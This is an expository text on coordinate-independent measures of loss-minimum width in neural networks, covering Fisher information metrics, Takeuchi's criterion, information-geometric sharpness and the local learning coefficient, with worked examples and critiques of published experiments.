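Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, gave the most awkward result. Among 20 networks trained with the same kind of augmentation, sharper networks tended to have larger generalization gaps, with Spearman correlations between 0.58 and 0.73. But the pattern reversed when averages were compared across kinds of training. Without augmentation, the average measure was 2.5 and the gap was 26.5 percentage points. With random crops and mirrored images, the measure rose to 4.3 while the gap fell to 17.9 points. Augmented images are harder to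 fit, so these networks may have been less confident, and lower confidence raises $p_t(1-p_t)$ even when generalization improves.

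## How do Riemannian metrics and Fisher information make width independent of coordinates?

Adaptive sharpness and relative flatness do not change when layers are rescaled, but other changes of coordinates can still alter them. Riemannian geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, offers a general solution. Curvature relates a rise in the loss to a distance moved, so if distances are the same in all coordinates, curvature is too.

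### Measuring curvature with a metric

A Riemannian metric assigns a positive-definite matrix $G$ (a symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive) to every point $w$. The squared length of a small change $u$ in $w$ is $u^\top G u$. If $G$ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary sum of squares, and the metric is called Euclidean.

Kristiadi and colleagues use a metric to repair the Hessian measures. Let $w=g(\eta)$ again describe the weights by new coordinates $\eta$, with $J$ the matrix of derivatives of $g$. A small change $v$ in the new coordinates moves the weights by $Jv$, which has squared length $v^\top J^\top GJv$. For lengths to stay the same, the metric in the new coordinates must therefore be $\hat G=J^\top GJ$. At a minimum the Hessian follows the same rule, $\hat H=J^\top HJ$, so

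$$\hat G^{-1}\hat H=J^{-1}G^{-1}J^{-\top}J^\top HJ=J^{-1}\,(G^{-1}H)\,J .$$

Two matrices related in this way have the same eigenvalues, and therefore the same trace and determinant. All three are coordinate-independent measures of sharpness.

The largest eigenvalue of $G^{-1}H$ is the maximum of $u^\top Hu/u^\top Gu$, the curvature per unit of squared length. For small $\rho$, the largest loss increase among parameter changes $u$ with $u^\top Gu\le\rho^2$ is $\rho^2/2$ times this eigenvalue. Gaussian noise with covariance $\sigma^2G^{-1}$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(G^{-1}H)$ on average. The metric therefore sets the shape of the ball of allowed changes or of the noise distribution.

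Recording $a$ in units of ten raised the ordinary Hessian trace at $(1,1)$ from 2 to 101. If we start from the Euclidean metric and transform it too, then

$$\hat G=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat H=\begin{pmatrix}100&10\\10&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat G^{-1}\hat H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.1\\10&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and the trace is 2 again.

Forgetting this step can affect practical comparisons. The Laplace marginal likelihood, a score for choosing between models, includes the determinant of the Hessian. Kristiadi and colleagues computed a log marginal likelihood of −212.7 for one trained network. When they rewrote the same network with weight normalization, the naive calculation gave −227.1, partly because weight normalization adds redundant parameters.

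The proof requires the gradient to be zero. With one weight $w=e^{s}$, the second derivative with respect to $s$ is $w^2L''+wL'$, and dividing by the transformed metric $w^2$ gives $L''+L'/w$ instead of $L''$. If training stops before the gradient reaches zero, the extra term $L'/w$ makes the width depend on coordinates again. Riemannian geometry corrects for this by adding a term to the Hessian that depends on how the metric varies from point to point, but standard software for computing derivatives leaves it out.

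### Why any metric will do

The proof holds for any metric $G$. Kristiadi and colleagues stress this because earlier work often presented invariance as a reason to use the Fisher information matrix in particular. Even the plain Hessian trace becomes invariant if we write it as $\operatorname{tr}(I^{-1}H)$ and transform the identity matrix along with the Hessian.

In practice, this means converting every network back to its original weights before measuring it. Two researchers who each choose the Euclidean metric in different coordinates will still get different values. They can use the geometry to translate their results, but not to decide whose metric is better.

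Nor does it solve the rescaling problem. At $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$, the Euclidean metric still gives traces of 2 and 100.01, because these are different points in the same coordinates. The metric with entries $1/a^2$ and $1/b^2$ does better:

$$G^{-1}H=\begin{pmatrix}a^2&0\\0&b^2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}b^2&1\\1&a^2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&a^2\\b^2&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad(ab=1).$$

Its trace is 2 at both points, because this metric measures relative changes. For positive weights, the metric is Euclidean in the coordinates $\ln a$ and $\ln b$, where rescaling adds a number to one coordinate and subtracts the same number from the other. In any network without zero weights, the metric with entries $1/w_i^2$ gives the adjusted trace and largest eigenvalue of adaptive sharpness.

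A metric gives symmetric copies of a network the same sharpness if the symmetry preserves lengths. Many metrics have this property, but they can rank different networks differently. For example, we can multiply one of them by a positive factor that depends only on the function the network computes. The new metric has the same invariances, but it divides each network's sharpness by that network's factor. By choosing the factors, we could put any finite set of networks that compute different functions in any order of sharpness. Invariance alone therefore doesn't determine how to compare different networks, so anyone proposing a measure has to justify its metric on other grounds.

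A comparison by Kristiadi and colleagues has this problem. They note that each optimizer implies a metric, which is Euclidean for plain gradient descent and built from past squared gradients for Adam. When they measured sharpness with each optimizer's own metric, Adam's minima were much sharper than those of stochastic gradient descent. Each value is independent of the coordinates, but the two were measured with different metrics. Squared gradients can become very small late in training, and dividing by them makes almost any curvature look large, so part of the difference may come from the metrics rather than the minima.

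### The Fisher information matrix

A classifier assigns a probability $p_w(y\mid x)$ to each possible label $y$ of an input $x$. It seems natural to measure a change in the weights by how much it changes these probabilities. The Fisher information matrix does this:

$$F(w)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(\cdot\mid x_i)}\Big[\nabla\ln p_w(y\mid x_i)\,\nabla\ln p_w(y\mid x_i)^\top\Big].$$

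The labels in the expectation come from the network's own predictions, so $F$ depends on the training inputs but not on their correct labels.

For a small change $u$, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_w\,\|\,p_{w+u}\big)\approx\tfrac12\,u^\top F(w)\,u .$$

This follows from expanding $\ln p_{w+u}$ to second order in $u$ and averaging over labels drawn from $p_w$. The first-order term vanishes because the probabilities sum to one, and the second-order term gives $F$. For example, a two-class classifier whose score gap is a single weight $w$ has $F=p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one class. $F$ is 0.105 for a gap of 2 and 0.018 for a gap of 4, so the same small change in the weight changes the predicted probabilities less when the network is more confident.

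$F$ is convenient to use. If we compute it from scratch in new coordinates, the chain rule gives $J^\top FJ$, so we don't have to remember which coordinates we started with. The same reasoning covers symmetries, because copies of a network related by a symmetry make the same predictions. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that a family of other matrices also transforms automatically, so this convenience is not unique to $F$.

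A stronger requirement singles out the Fisher metric. The metric must not change when we replace the data with a sufficient statistic, which is a summary that keeps everything the data reveal about the parameters. By Chentsov's theorem, only the Fisher metric meets this requirement, up to a constant factor, which rules out the arbitrary factors from the previous argument. *Naturalness and Fisher Information* (2026) uses this theorem to build a measure of fine-tuning. The theorem is a good reason to measure distances between probability distributions with $F$, but it has no bearing on whether sharpness measured this way predicts test error.

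### Zero lengths, pseudo-inverses and damping

In large networks, $F$ is not a proper metric, because some changes in the weights have length zero. The two-weight example already shows this. Treat the output $ab$ as the mean of a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, so that half the squared error is minus the log-probability up to a constant. Then

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}b^2&ab\\ab&a^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

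Moving along the curve $ab=1$ does not change the prediction, so $F$ has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse. At the minima, where $ab=1$, $F$ equals the Hessian.

With $K$ classes, each training example adds at most $K-1$ to the rank of $F$, because the example's class probabilities must add up to one. For 50,000 images in ten classes, the rank is at most 450,000, so a VGG-16 network with 134 million weights has more than 133 million independent directions of zero length. Most of the other directions may be very short too. In a small three-class network with 5,393 weights, Jang, Lee and colleagues found only a few large eigenvalues, with the rest close to zero (*A Reparametrization-Invariant Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry*, 2022).

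One remedy is the pseudo-inverse $F^\dagger$, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros unchanged. If a gradient $v$ can be written as $v=Fx$, then $v^\top F^\dagger v=x^\top Fx$, which is the same in all coordinates. But $\operatorname{tr}(F^\dagger H)$ can change if the Hessian $H$ has curvature in directions that $F$ assigns zero length. For example, let $F$ be diagonal with entries 1 and 0, and let $H$ be the identity matrix, so the trace is 1. Changing to coordinates $\eta$ with $w_1=\eta_1$ and $w_2=\eta_1+\eta_2$ leaves $F$ the same but raises the first diagonal entry of $H$, and therefore the trace, to 2.

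The usual remedy is damping, which replaces $F$ with $F+\lambda I$ for a small $\lambda$. Transforming the damping term as well keeps the result independent of coordinates, but symmetric copies may still get different values. In the two-weight example, $\operatorname{tr}\big((F+\lambda I)^{-1}H\big)$ equals $s/(s+\lambda)$ with $s=a^2+b^2$. For $\lambda=1$, this is 0.67 at $(1,1)$ and 0.99 at $(10,\,0.1)$.

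Another common shortcut is to keep only the diagonal of $F$, which guarantees invariance only when each new coordinate depends on a single old one. Many of the measures below are therefore invariant in theory, but the approximations researchers compute are not.

### The Fisher–Rao norm

Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, use the Fisher matrix to measure the size of the weights instead of the curvature of the loss. Their Fisher–Rao norm is defined by

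$$\|w\|_{\rm FR}^2=w^\top F(w)\,w .$$

They also use an empirical version, in which the labels come from the data. When the labels are drawn from the network's predictions instead, the squared norm is the expected curvature of the loss in the direction of $w$, so it measures how much the predictions change when all weights grow by the same percentage.

In a ReLU network without biases, this has a simple formula. Multiplying all weights in $D$ layers by $r$ multiplies the output $f$ by $r^D$. Differentiating at $r=1$ shows that the derivative of $f$ in the direction of $w$ is $Df$, and the chain rule then gives

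$$\|w\|_{\rm FR}^2=D^2\;\mathbb{E}\left[\Big\langle\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial f},\,f\Big\rangle^2\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The right-hand side contains only the number of layers, the outputs and the loss. Two weight settings of the same architecture that compute the same function must therefore have the same norm, whichever symmetry connects them. In the two-weight example, the squared norm is $4a^2b^2$, which is 4 at every minimum.

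But the norm depends on the coordinates. It measures $w$ as an arrow from the origin, and a nonlinear change of coordinates doesn't turn that arrow into the one from the new origin. In the coordinates $\ln a$ and $\ln b$, the squared norm at a minimum is $(\ln a+\ln b)^2=0$ instead of 4. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that only linear changes of coordinates leave the norm exactly the same. For nonlinear changes, they claim an "infinitesimal invariance", which means the lengths of very small steps stay the same.

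They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 200 to 1,000 units on CIFAR-10, with varying shares of random labels. The empirical norm and the generalization gap both fell as the networks grew wider and rose with the share of random labels. In one comparison, the norm was 22.7 with true labels and 36.0 with random ones. Random labels are a fairly easy test, though, and the norm did worst in Petzka and colleagues' comparison of networks trained on correct labels.

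Confidence may be part of the reason. For a two-class network with score gap $z$ and labels drawn from its predictions, the squared norm of one example is $D^2z^2p(1-p)$. Apart from the factor $D^2$, this equals the adjusted curvature of the one-weight classifier used earlier for adaptive sharpness, so scaling up the outputs can lower the norm too.

### Takeuchi's criterion

The measures so far start with a notion of width and then look for a link with generalization. In 1976 the statistician Takeuchi worked in the opposite direction and derived a formula for the generalization gap itself:

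$$\text{expected gap}\approx\frac1m\operatorname{tr}\big(H^{-1}C\big),\qquad C=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\ell\,\nabla\ell^\top\big].$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the expected loss on new data, and $C$ is the covariance of the individual examples' gradients, computed with their real labels.

To derive the formula, let $w^*$ minimize the expected loss and $\hat w$ the training loss. At $w^*$, the gradient of the training loss is an average of $m$ random gradients with mean zero, so its covariance is $C/m$. The difference $\hat w-w^*$ is about $-H^{-1}$ times this gradient, so its covariance is $H^{-1}CH^{-1}/m$. On average, the expected loss is $\operatorname{tr}(H^{-1}C)/(2m)$ higher at $\hat w$ than at $w^*$, and the training loss is lower by the same amount. Adding the two differences gives $\operatorname{tr}(H^{-1}C)/m$.

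In new coordinates, $H$ and $C$ become $J^\top HJ$ and $J^\top CJ$, so the trace stays the same. The Hessian effectively serves as the metric. Because it appears as an inverse, a sharper minimum has a *smaller* gap if the gradient noise stays the same, contrary to the usual intuition about flat minima. Steep curvature keeps random variation in the data from moving the weights far.

*On the interplay between noise and curvature* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019) includes an example that shows why curvature alone doesn't determine the expected gap. Suppose we estimate the mean of some numbers by minimizing half the average squared error. The second derivative is 1 however much the numbers vary, but $C$ is their variance $\sigma^2$ and the expected gap is $\sigma^2/m$. Doubling their standard deviation therefore quadruples the gap without changing the sharpness.

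If the model's probabilities are exactly right, $H=C=F$, and the formula reduces to the number of weights divided by $m$. This is the correction in Akaike's information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models.

Thomas and colleagues tested Takeuchi's formula on logistic regression, two small fully connected networks and two small convolutional ones. They used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, all reduced to 7 by 7 grayscale images so that they could compute the full matrices. They also varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of training examples. The formula tracked the generalization gap closely across all these networks, much better than the Hessian trace did. Replacing $H$ with $F$ made almost no difference.

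However, they computed both matrices on test data. The gradient of an example is large when the network gives its correct class a low probability, so $C$ already reflects how badly the network does on the test set. The Hessian trace was computed on the same test images but contained little information about their labels, because it was close to the trace of $F$. The experiment supports the formula, but it doesn't show that one could predict the gap from training data. To invert the Hessian, they also discarded eigenvalues below a thousandth of the largest. This choice of which eigenvalues to discard depends on the coordinates, because the eigenvalues of the plain Hessian do.

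Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, training more than 5,000 networks with twelve architectures on four datasets. Exact computation for even a small residual network would have needed over 200 terabytes of memory, so for larger networks they used the diagonals of the matrices or the ratio $\operatorname{tr}C/\operatorname{tr}H$. This ratio is not invariant in general, even under rescaling.

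They found that the criterion works near the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the weights move so little during training that the network behaves almost like a linear model. They used the number of weights per training example as a rough indicator of this regime. When this ratio was high, the criterion correlated strongly with the gap, while the traces of $H$, $F$ and $C$ on their own showed no correlation with it. In a small three-layer network with far fewer weights than examples, the criterion's correlation with the gap was negative even when they computed the criterion exactly.

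Naganuma and colleagues acknowledge that the indicator is crude, and the settings also differed in dataset and architecture. The formula was derived for a fixed number of weights and an increasing amount of data, so it is odd that it works best with up to 3,357 weights per example. They argue that the tangent kernel regime restores the conditions of the derivation, including a unique best weight vector. But a Hessian estimated from so few examples has no inverse, so the approximations must be partly responsible for how well the formula works. They left out batch normalization and data augmentation to stay close to the regime, and most networks in practical use fall outside it because they learn new features during training.

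### Information-geometric sharpness

Jang and colleagues combine the Fisher metric with the gradients of individual training examples. Their information-geometric sharpness is

$$\mathrm{IGS}(w)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\nabla\ell_i^\top F^\dagger\,\nabla\ell_i=\operatorname{tr}\big(F^\dagger C_{\rm train}\big),$$

where $C_{\rm train}$ is the gradient covariance on the training set. Apart from the factor $1/m$, this is Takeuchi's criterion with $F$ in place of the Hessian and training data in place of new data. It contains no second derivatives of the loss, so it is "sharpness" only in a loose sense.

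Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so a direction that has no effect on the predictions has no effect on any example's loss. Every $\nabla\ell_i$ can therefore be written as $Fx$ for some $x$, which makes the measure invariant under changes of coordinates and smooth symmetries even though it uses a pseudo-inverse. Jang and colleagues checked this with the nonlinear map of Dinh and colleagues. The measure stayed the same, but the Hessian trace, the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness all changed.

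A single example shows what the measure contains. Take a two-class network with score gap $z$, and let $p$ be the probability of the true class. The loss is $-\ln p$, and its derivative with respect to $z$ is $-(1-p)$. If $z$ depends on a weight with derivative $z'$, the loss has gradient $-(1-p)z'$ and the Fisher information is $p(1-p)z'^2$. So

$$\mathrm{IGS}=\frac{(1-p)^2z'^2}{p(1-p)z'^2}=\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

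The factor $z'$, which depends on how we parametrize the network, cancels. The result is the same for any number of weights and classes, as long as the weights can change the scores freely. However, the cancellation also removes all other information about the shape of the loss. Since the loss is $\ell=-\ln p$, the measure equals $e^{\ell}-1$, which depends only on the training loss.

This extends to many examples. Suppose the network is large enough for the weights to change each training example's scores independently of the others. To find the contribution of example $i$, we can choose an $x$ that changes only the scores of that example, and the same calculation gives $m(1-p_i)/p_i$. Averaging over the training set,

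$$\mathrm{IGS}=\sum_{i=1}^m\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

In this case, the exact measure depends only on the probabilities that the network gives to its training labels, so two networks with the same training probabilities get the same value even if one generalizes far better. The measure can depend on more than these probabilities when the network is too small to adjust its outputs on each example independently, or when $F$ is replaced with an approximation.

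Jang and colleagues compared their measure with four others, including one built on a quotient manifold, the space in which all rescaled copies of a network count as a single point. These are the correlation coefficients with the generalization gap:

| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Information-geometric sharpness | 0.660 | 0.610 |
| Hessian trace | 0.608 | 0.544 |
| Relative flatness | 0.570 | 0.555 |
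| Quotient-manifold measure | 0.565 | 0.538 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.366 | 0.233 |

Their measure came first on both datasets, but its lead over the Hessian trace was only 0.05 to 0.07. The Hessian trace has neither kind of invariance, yet it did about as well as the rescaling-invariant measures or better. This may be because the networks didn't differ much in how their weights were scaled. The gaps in loss on CIFAR-10 were also unusually large, roughly 2.5 to 3.1. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3, so these networks must have been very confident in many wrong answers.

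They also connect the measure with a margin, the distance the weights must move before a training example reaches the boundary between two classes. Under their approximation, a smaller measure means a larger margin. But the approximation treats the loss as a straight line all the way to the boundary, which is a poor assumption for confident predictions. At $p=0.99$, the score gap must fall from 4.6 to 0 to reach the boundary. The slope of the loss at $p=0.99$ is only 0.01, so the straight-line approximation gives a required fall of 68.

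The measure did better as a training method. Jang and colleagues compared it with SGD, SAM and ASAM, using three runs each. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Data and network | SGD | SAM | ASAM | IGS penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.13 | 98.62 | 98.65 | 98.65 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 92.75 | 93.61 | 93.78 | 93.81 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 94.08 | 95.22 | 95.36 | 94.96 |
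| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 95.98 | 96.70 | 97.03 | 96.57 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-11 | 72.25 | 73.69 | 73.61 | 74.24 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 73.14 | 75.90 | 75.87 | 76.07 |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 80.55 | 82.20 | 82.38 | 82.44 |

The penalty beat SGD in every row and performed about as well as SAM and ASAM. For speed, the training runs minimized the loss after an uphill step of $\rho F^\dagger\nabla\ell$ instead of penalizing the measure defined above. They computed this step from the gradient of a whole mini-batch and an approximate Fisher matrix, which makes the method close to SAM with a differently shaped step. The gains support this kind of training, but they are only weak evidence that the original measure can rank finished networks.

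### The trace of Fisher-inverse times Hessian

The most direct way to combine the Fisher matrix with curvature is to set $G=F$ in the trace of $G^{-1}H$. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, do exactly this, and define

$$S_R=\operatorname{tr}\big(F^{-1}H\big).$$

The invariance proof holds when $F$ is invertible. But $F$ and $H$ are often nearly the same matrix, and if they are equal, $\mathrm{tr}(F^{-1}H)$ is the number of dimensions, however wide the minimum is.

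In the two-weight example, $F=H$ at every minimum. With the pseudo-inverse, $F^\dagger H$ projects onto the one direction that changes the prediction, so its trace is 1. If we replace the input 1 with 10, the curvature of the loss at the same weights becomes a hundred times as large, but $F$ grows by the same factor and $S_R$ is still 1. $S_R$ counts the directions that change the prediction but doesn't measure how sharply the loss curves along them.

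How far this carries over to real networks depends on how close the Hessian is to the Fisher matrix $F$. In ReLU networks trained with softmax and cross-entropy, the two agree within a single layer, so their diagonals match. But second derivatives that mix two layers contain an extra term proportional to the prediction errors, so Naganuma and colleagues go too far in stating that the full matrices are exactly equal. The same term appears with squared error. At $a=b=1$ with a target of 0, the mixed entry is 2 in the Hessian and 1 in the Fisher matrix. Still, Thomas and colleagues found that the full matrices were closely aligned and similar in scale in their trained networks. An exact $S_R$ would then be close to the rank of $F$, which may hardly differ between networks of the same size trained on the same data.

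Ahmed and colleagues do not address this, and their experiments hide it. They estimate only the diagonals and add damping, which gives $\sum_iH_{ii}/(F_{ii}+\lambda)$. In a ReLU network, an exact version without damping would simply count the weights with nonzero curvature. Their reported values instead vary from 388 to more than 800,000:

| Data | Batch size | $S_R$ | Hessian trace | Ratio | Test accuracy |
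|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32 | 388 | 0.8 | 485 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 128 | 12,285 | 24.6 | 499 | 98.1% |
| MNIST | 512 | 71,656 | 143.7 | 499 | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 128,412 | 299.0 | 429 | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 386,247 | 825.7 | 468 | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 802,797 | 1,658.8 | 484 | 76.6% |

The ratio between the two measures is almost constant. We would expect this if a damping constant of about 0.002 outweighed nearly all the Fisher entries, since dividing by a constant only rescales the Hessian trace. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the proportionality to a Fisher matrix that is about equally large in all directions. Under either explanation, $S_R$ gives almost no information beyond the Hessian trace in these runs. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is only approximately invariant, and report that it changes under rescaling, though less than the Hessian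 trace does.

The theoretical links with generalization are no stronger. Their PAC-Bayes bound is

$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\left(\frac{d^2/\sigma_0^2}{S_R\,\lambda_{\min}(F)}+\ln\frac1\delta\right)},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights, $\sigma_0$ the spread of the prior and $\lambda_{\min}(F)$ the smallest eigenvalue of $F$. They describe the bound as increasing in $S_R$, but $S_R$ is in the denominator, so the formula favors sharp minima. When $F$ is singular, $\lambda_{\min}(F)$ is zero and the bound is infinite. Their argument that stochastic gradient descent prefers minima with low $S_R$ has a similar gap. It shows that the probability of ending near a minimum depends on the determinant of $H$ alone, and they then multiply and divide by the determinant of $F$, a step they themselves call an algebraic identity.

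Lower $S_R$ went with higher accuracy across batch sizes on MNIST, but not on CIFAR-10, where the middle batch size was the most accurate. Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 cut $S_R$ from 386,314 to 95,287, but accuracy also fell, from 80.7% to 60.9%. Ahmed and colleagues blame unstable training for this and argue that the measure is reliable only after the optimizer has converged.

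$S_R$ and the Hessian trace ranked Adam and stochastic gradient descent differently on CIFAR-10. Adam had a lower $S_R$ (226,738 against 386,247) but a higher Hessian trace (1,158 against 826). Adam's accuracy was slightly lower (79.4% against 80.3%), so in this one comparison the Hessian trace, which has no reparametrization invariance, ranked the two optimizers correctly.

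## Can width be measured as a volume?

The oldest argument for wide minima defined width as the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum. In a ReLU network this volume is infinite, so it cannot rank networks. Measuring the volume under a prior over the weights, as PAC-Bayes bounds do, makes it finite. The width is then the probability that weights drawn from the prior land in the low-loss region.

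### What a prior repairs

In the two-weight example, the loss is below 0.005 when $a$ is positive and $ab$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. If we draw $a$ and $b$ from Gaussian distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they land in this strip about 1.3% of the time.

This probability does not depend on the coordinates, provided we transform the prior too. If we record $a$ in units of ten, its prior standard deviation becomes 0.1, and the probability is still 1.3%. In general, the transformed density contains a factor $|\det J|$, which cancels the stretching of volumes.

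The probability depends on the prior. It falls to about 0.15% if the prior has a standard deviation of 0.5 for both weights. A common prior is the distribution used to initialize the weights, but engineers chose that distribution to make training stable, not to measure width.

Symmetries are still a problem if we measure only the volume near the trained weights. The standard Gaussian density is about $2\times10^{21}$ times lower at $(10,\,0.1)$ than at $(1,1)$, although one is a rescaled copy of the other. No prior can give every rescaled copy of a small box the same positive probability, because we could pick infinitely many copies that don't overlap, and their total probability would exceed 1. We can avoid this problem by measuring how fast the local volume shrinks instead of how large it is, or by adding up the probability of all weights that compute the same function.

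### The local learning coefficient

Watanabe developed singular learning theory for statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted its central quantity to single minima. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the weights in a small ball around $w^*$ whose loss is less than $\epsilon$ above $L(w^*)$. As $\epsilon$ goes to zero,

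$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\ln\tfrac1\epsilon\big)^{k-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, and $k$ is a positive integer. In the theory, $L$ is the expected loss on new data, but in practice researchers use the training loss. A small $\lambda$ means a lot of volume remains as the tolerance shrinks. If we ignore the logarithm, halving the tolerance adds $\lambda$ bits to the description of the region.

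For the loss $a^2+b^2$, the region is a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. For $a^2b^2$, the condition is $|ab|<\sqrt\epsilon$, which describes a cross along the two axes. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, its area is

$$4\left(\sqrt\epsilon+\int_{\sqrt\epsilon}^{1}\frac{\sqrt\epsilon}{a}\,da\right)=4\sqrt\epsilon\left(1+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\epsilon\right),$$

so $\lambda=\tfrac12$ and $k=2$. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the disc a hundred times smaller, but the cross only about six times smaller.

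For more complicated losses, one changes variables until the loss is a product of powers $u_j^{2k_j}$ and the volume element contains factors $u_j^{h_j}$. The exponent is the smallest value of $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$. For $a^2+b^2$, substituting $a=r$ and $b=rt$ gives $r^2(1+t^2)$ and adds a factor $r$ to the area element, so the exponent is again $(1+1)/2=1$. For $a^2b^2$, both variables give $\tfrac12$, and this tie produces the logarithm.

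The invariance proof uses the limit. On a small enough ball, a smooth invertible change of coordinates multiplies local volumes by factors between two positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The new volume therefore satisfies

$$c_1V(\epsilon)\le\hat V(\epsilon)\le c_2V(\epsilon),$$

and constant factors cannot change an exponent. A smooth prior that is positive at $w^*$ has no effect on $\lambda$ for the same reason. Rescaling a ReLU layer is also a smooth invertible map, and it preserves the loss, so rescaled copies have the same exponent. At both $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$, $\lambda=\tfrac12$.

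The exponent $\lambda$ is invariant, but it ignores ordinary curvature, so it is hardly a measure of width in the usual sense. Whenever the Hessian is invertible, $\lambda$ is half the number of weights. With two weights, for example, $\lambda=1$ whether the Hessian eigenvalues are 100 and 1 or 60 and 60. Like $\operatorname{tr}(F^{-1}H)$, $\lambda$ is mainly a count of the directions that affect the loss, although directions in which the loss rises more slowly than a quadratic count for less.

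The function alone does not determine the exponent either. Suppose a linear network multiplies its input by $ab^2$ and the target is 0, so the loss is proportional to $a^2b^4$. The exponent is $\tfrac12$ at $(0,1)$ and $\tfrac14$ at $(1,0)$, although the network outputs zero at both points. No smooth symmetry connects them.

The reason to expect a link with generalization comes from Bayesian statistics. If we average predictions over the posterior distribution of the weights, the expected excess loss on new data is about $\lambda/m$ for large $m$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest coefficient among the global minima. When the weights are uniquely determined, this is the number of weights divided by $2m$. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) contrasts this classical result with the behavior of neural networks. But ordinary training produces a single set of weights, and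 Lau and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the link holds outside the Bayesian setting.

### Estimating the coefficient

It is impractical to measure the volume at ever smaller tolerances in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead draw random weights near $w^*$ and average the increase in loss:

$$\hat\lambda=m\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)]-L(w^*)\big),\qquad \text{density of }w\ \propto\ e^{-m\beta L(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2},$$

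with $\beta=1/\ln m$. The term with $\gamma$ keeps the samples close to $w^*$.

In a direction with curvature $h$, the samples are approximately Gaussian with variance $1/(m\beta h+\gamma)$. That direction therefore adds

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{m\beta h}{m\beta h+\gamma}$$

to the estimate, which is close to $\tfrac12$ if the curvature is well above $\gamma/(m\beta)$ and close to 0 if it is well below. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) derives a similar threshold, and compares each estimate with that of a quadratic approximation on the same samples to isolate what curvature can't explain.

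The threshold breaks the invariance because the term with $\gamma$ measures Euclidean distance. With 100 training examples and $\gamma=100$, the formula gives about 0.15 at $(1,1)$ and 0.48 at $(10,\,0.1)$. With 50,000 examples and $\gamma=1$, it gives 0.50 at both points, so the problem can be negligible. In a large network, however, many directions may have curvatures near the threshold. Curvature also falls as a network becomes more confident, so the estimate can fall even though multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change the true coefficient.

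The sampling method adds a second dependence on the scale of the weights. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics repeatedly moves the weights a short step downhill and adds Gaussian noise:

$$\Delta w=-\tfrac{s}{2}\big(m\beta\nabla L(w)+\gamma(w-w^*)\big)+\mathcal N(0,\,sI).$$

If the step size $s$ is too small, the samples don't spread far enough and the estimate is too low. If $s$ is too large, the estimate is too high or the process diverges. With 50,000 examples and $s=10^{-5}$, the process diverges where the curvature exceeds about 87. The estimate at $(1,1)$ would be 0.51, but the samples would diverge at $(10,\,0.1)$, where the curvature is 100.

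Lau and colleagues rescaled small ReLU networks and found that the estimate stayed the same while the scaling factor varied over eight orders of magnitude. To get this result, they adjusted each layer's step size by hand using the scaling factor, which isn't known for an ordinary trained network. The method in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) adapts the step sizes automatically but keeps the Euclidean term with $\gamma$.

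The sampling formula is also still only conjectured to converge to the true coefficient for suitable $\gamma$. The best evidence comes from deep linear networks, where a formula gives the exact learning coefficient. The estimates were accurate in over 500 tests on random deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights. For networks with nonlinear activations, the true values are generally unknown, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between similar networks.

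### Does the coefficient track generalization?

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five learning rates, seven batch sizes and ten momentum values, changing one setting at a time and using five random seeds. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all led to higher test accuracy and a lower estimated coefficient. They plotted these results but did not report correlation coefficients.

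Batch size and learning rate are fairly easy tests, since ordinary sharpness did well on both in Kwon and colleagues' experiment. Weight decay is a harder test, because ordinary sharpness ranked those networks in the wrong order, so it is more encouraging that the estimated coefficient also fell with stronger weight decay. But all these experiments vary training settings, which may also affect accuracy in other ways.

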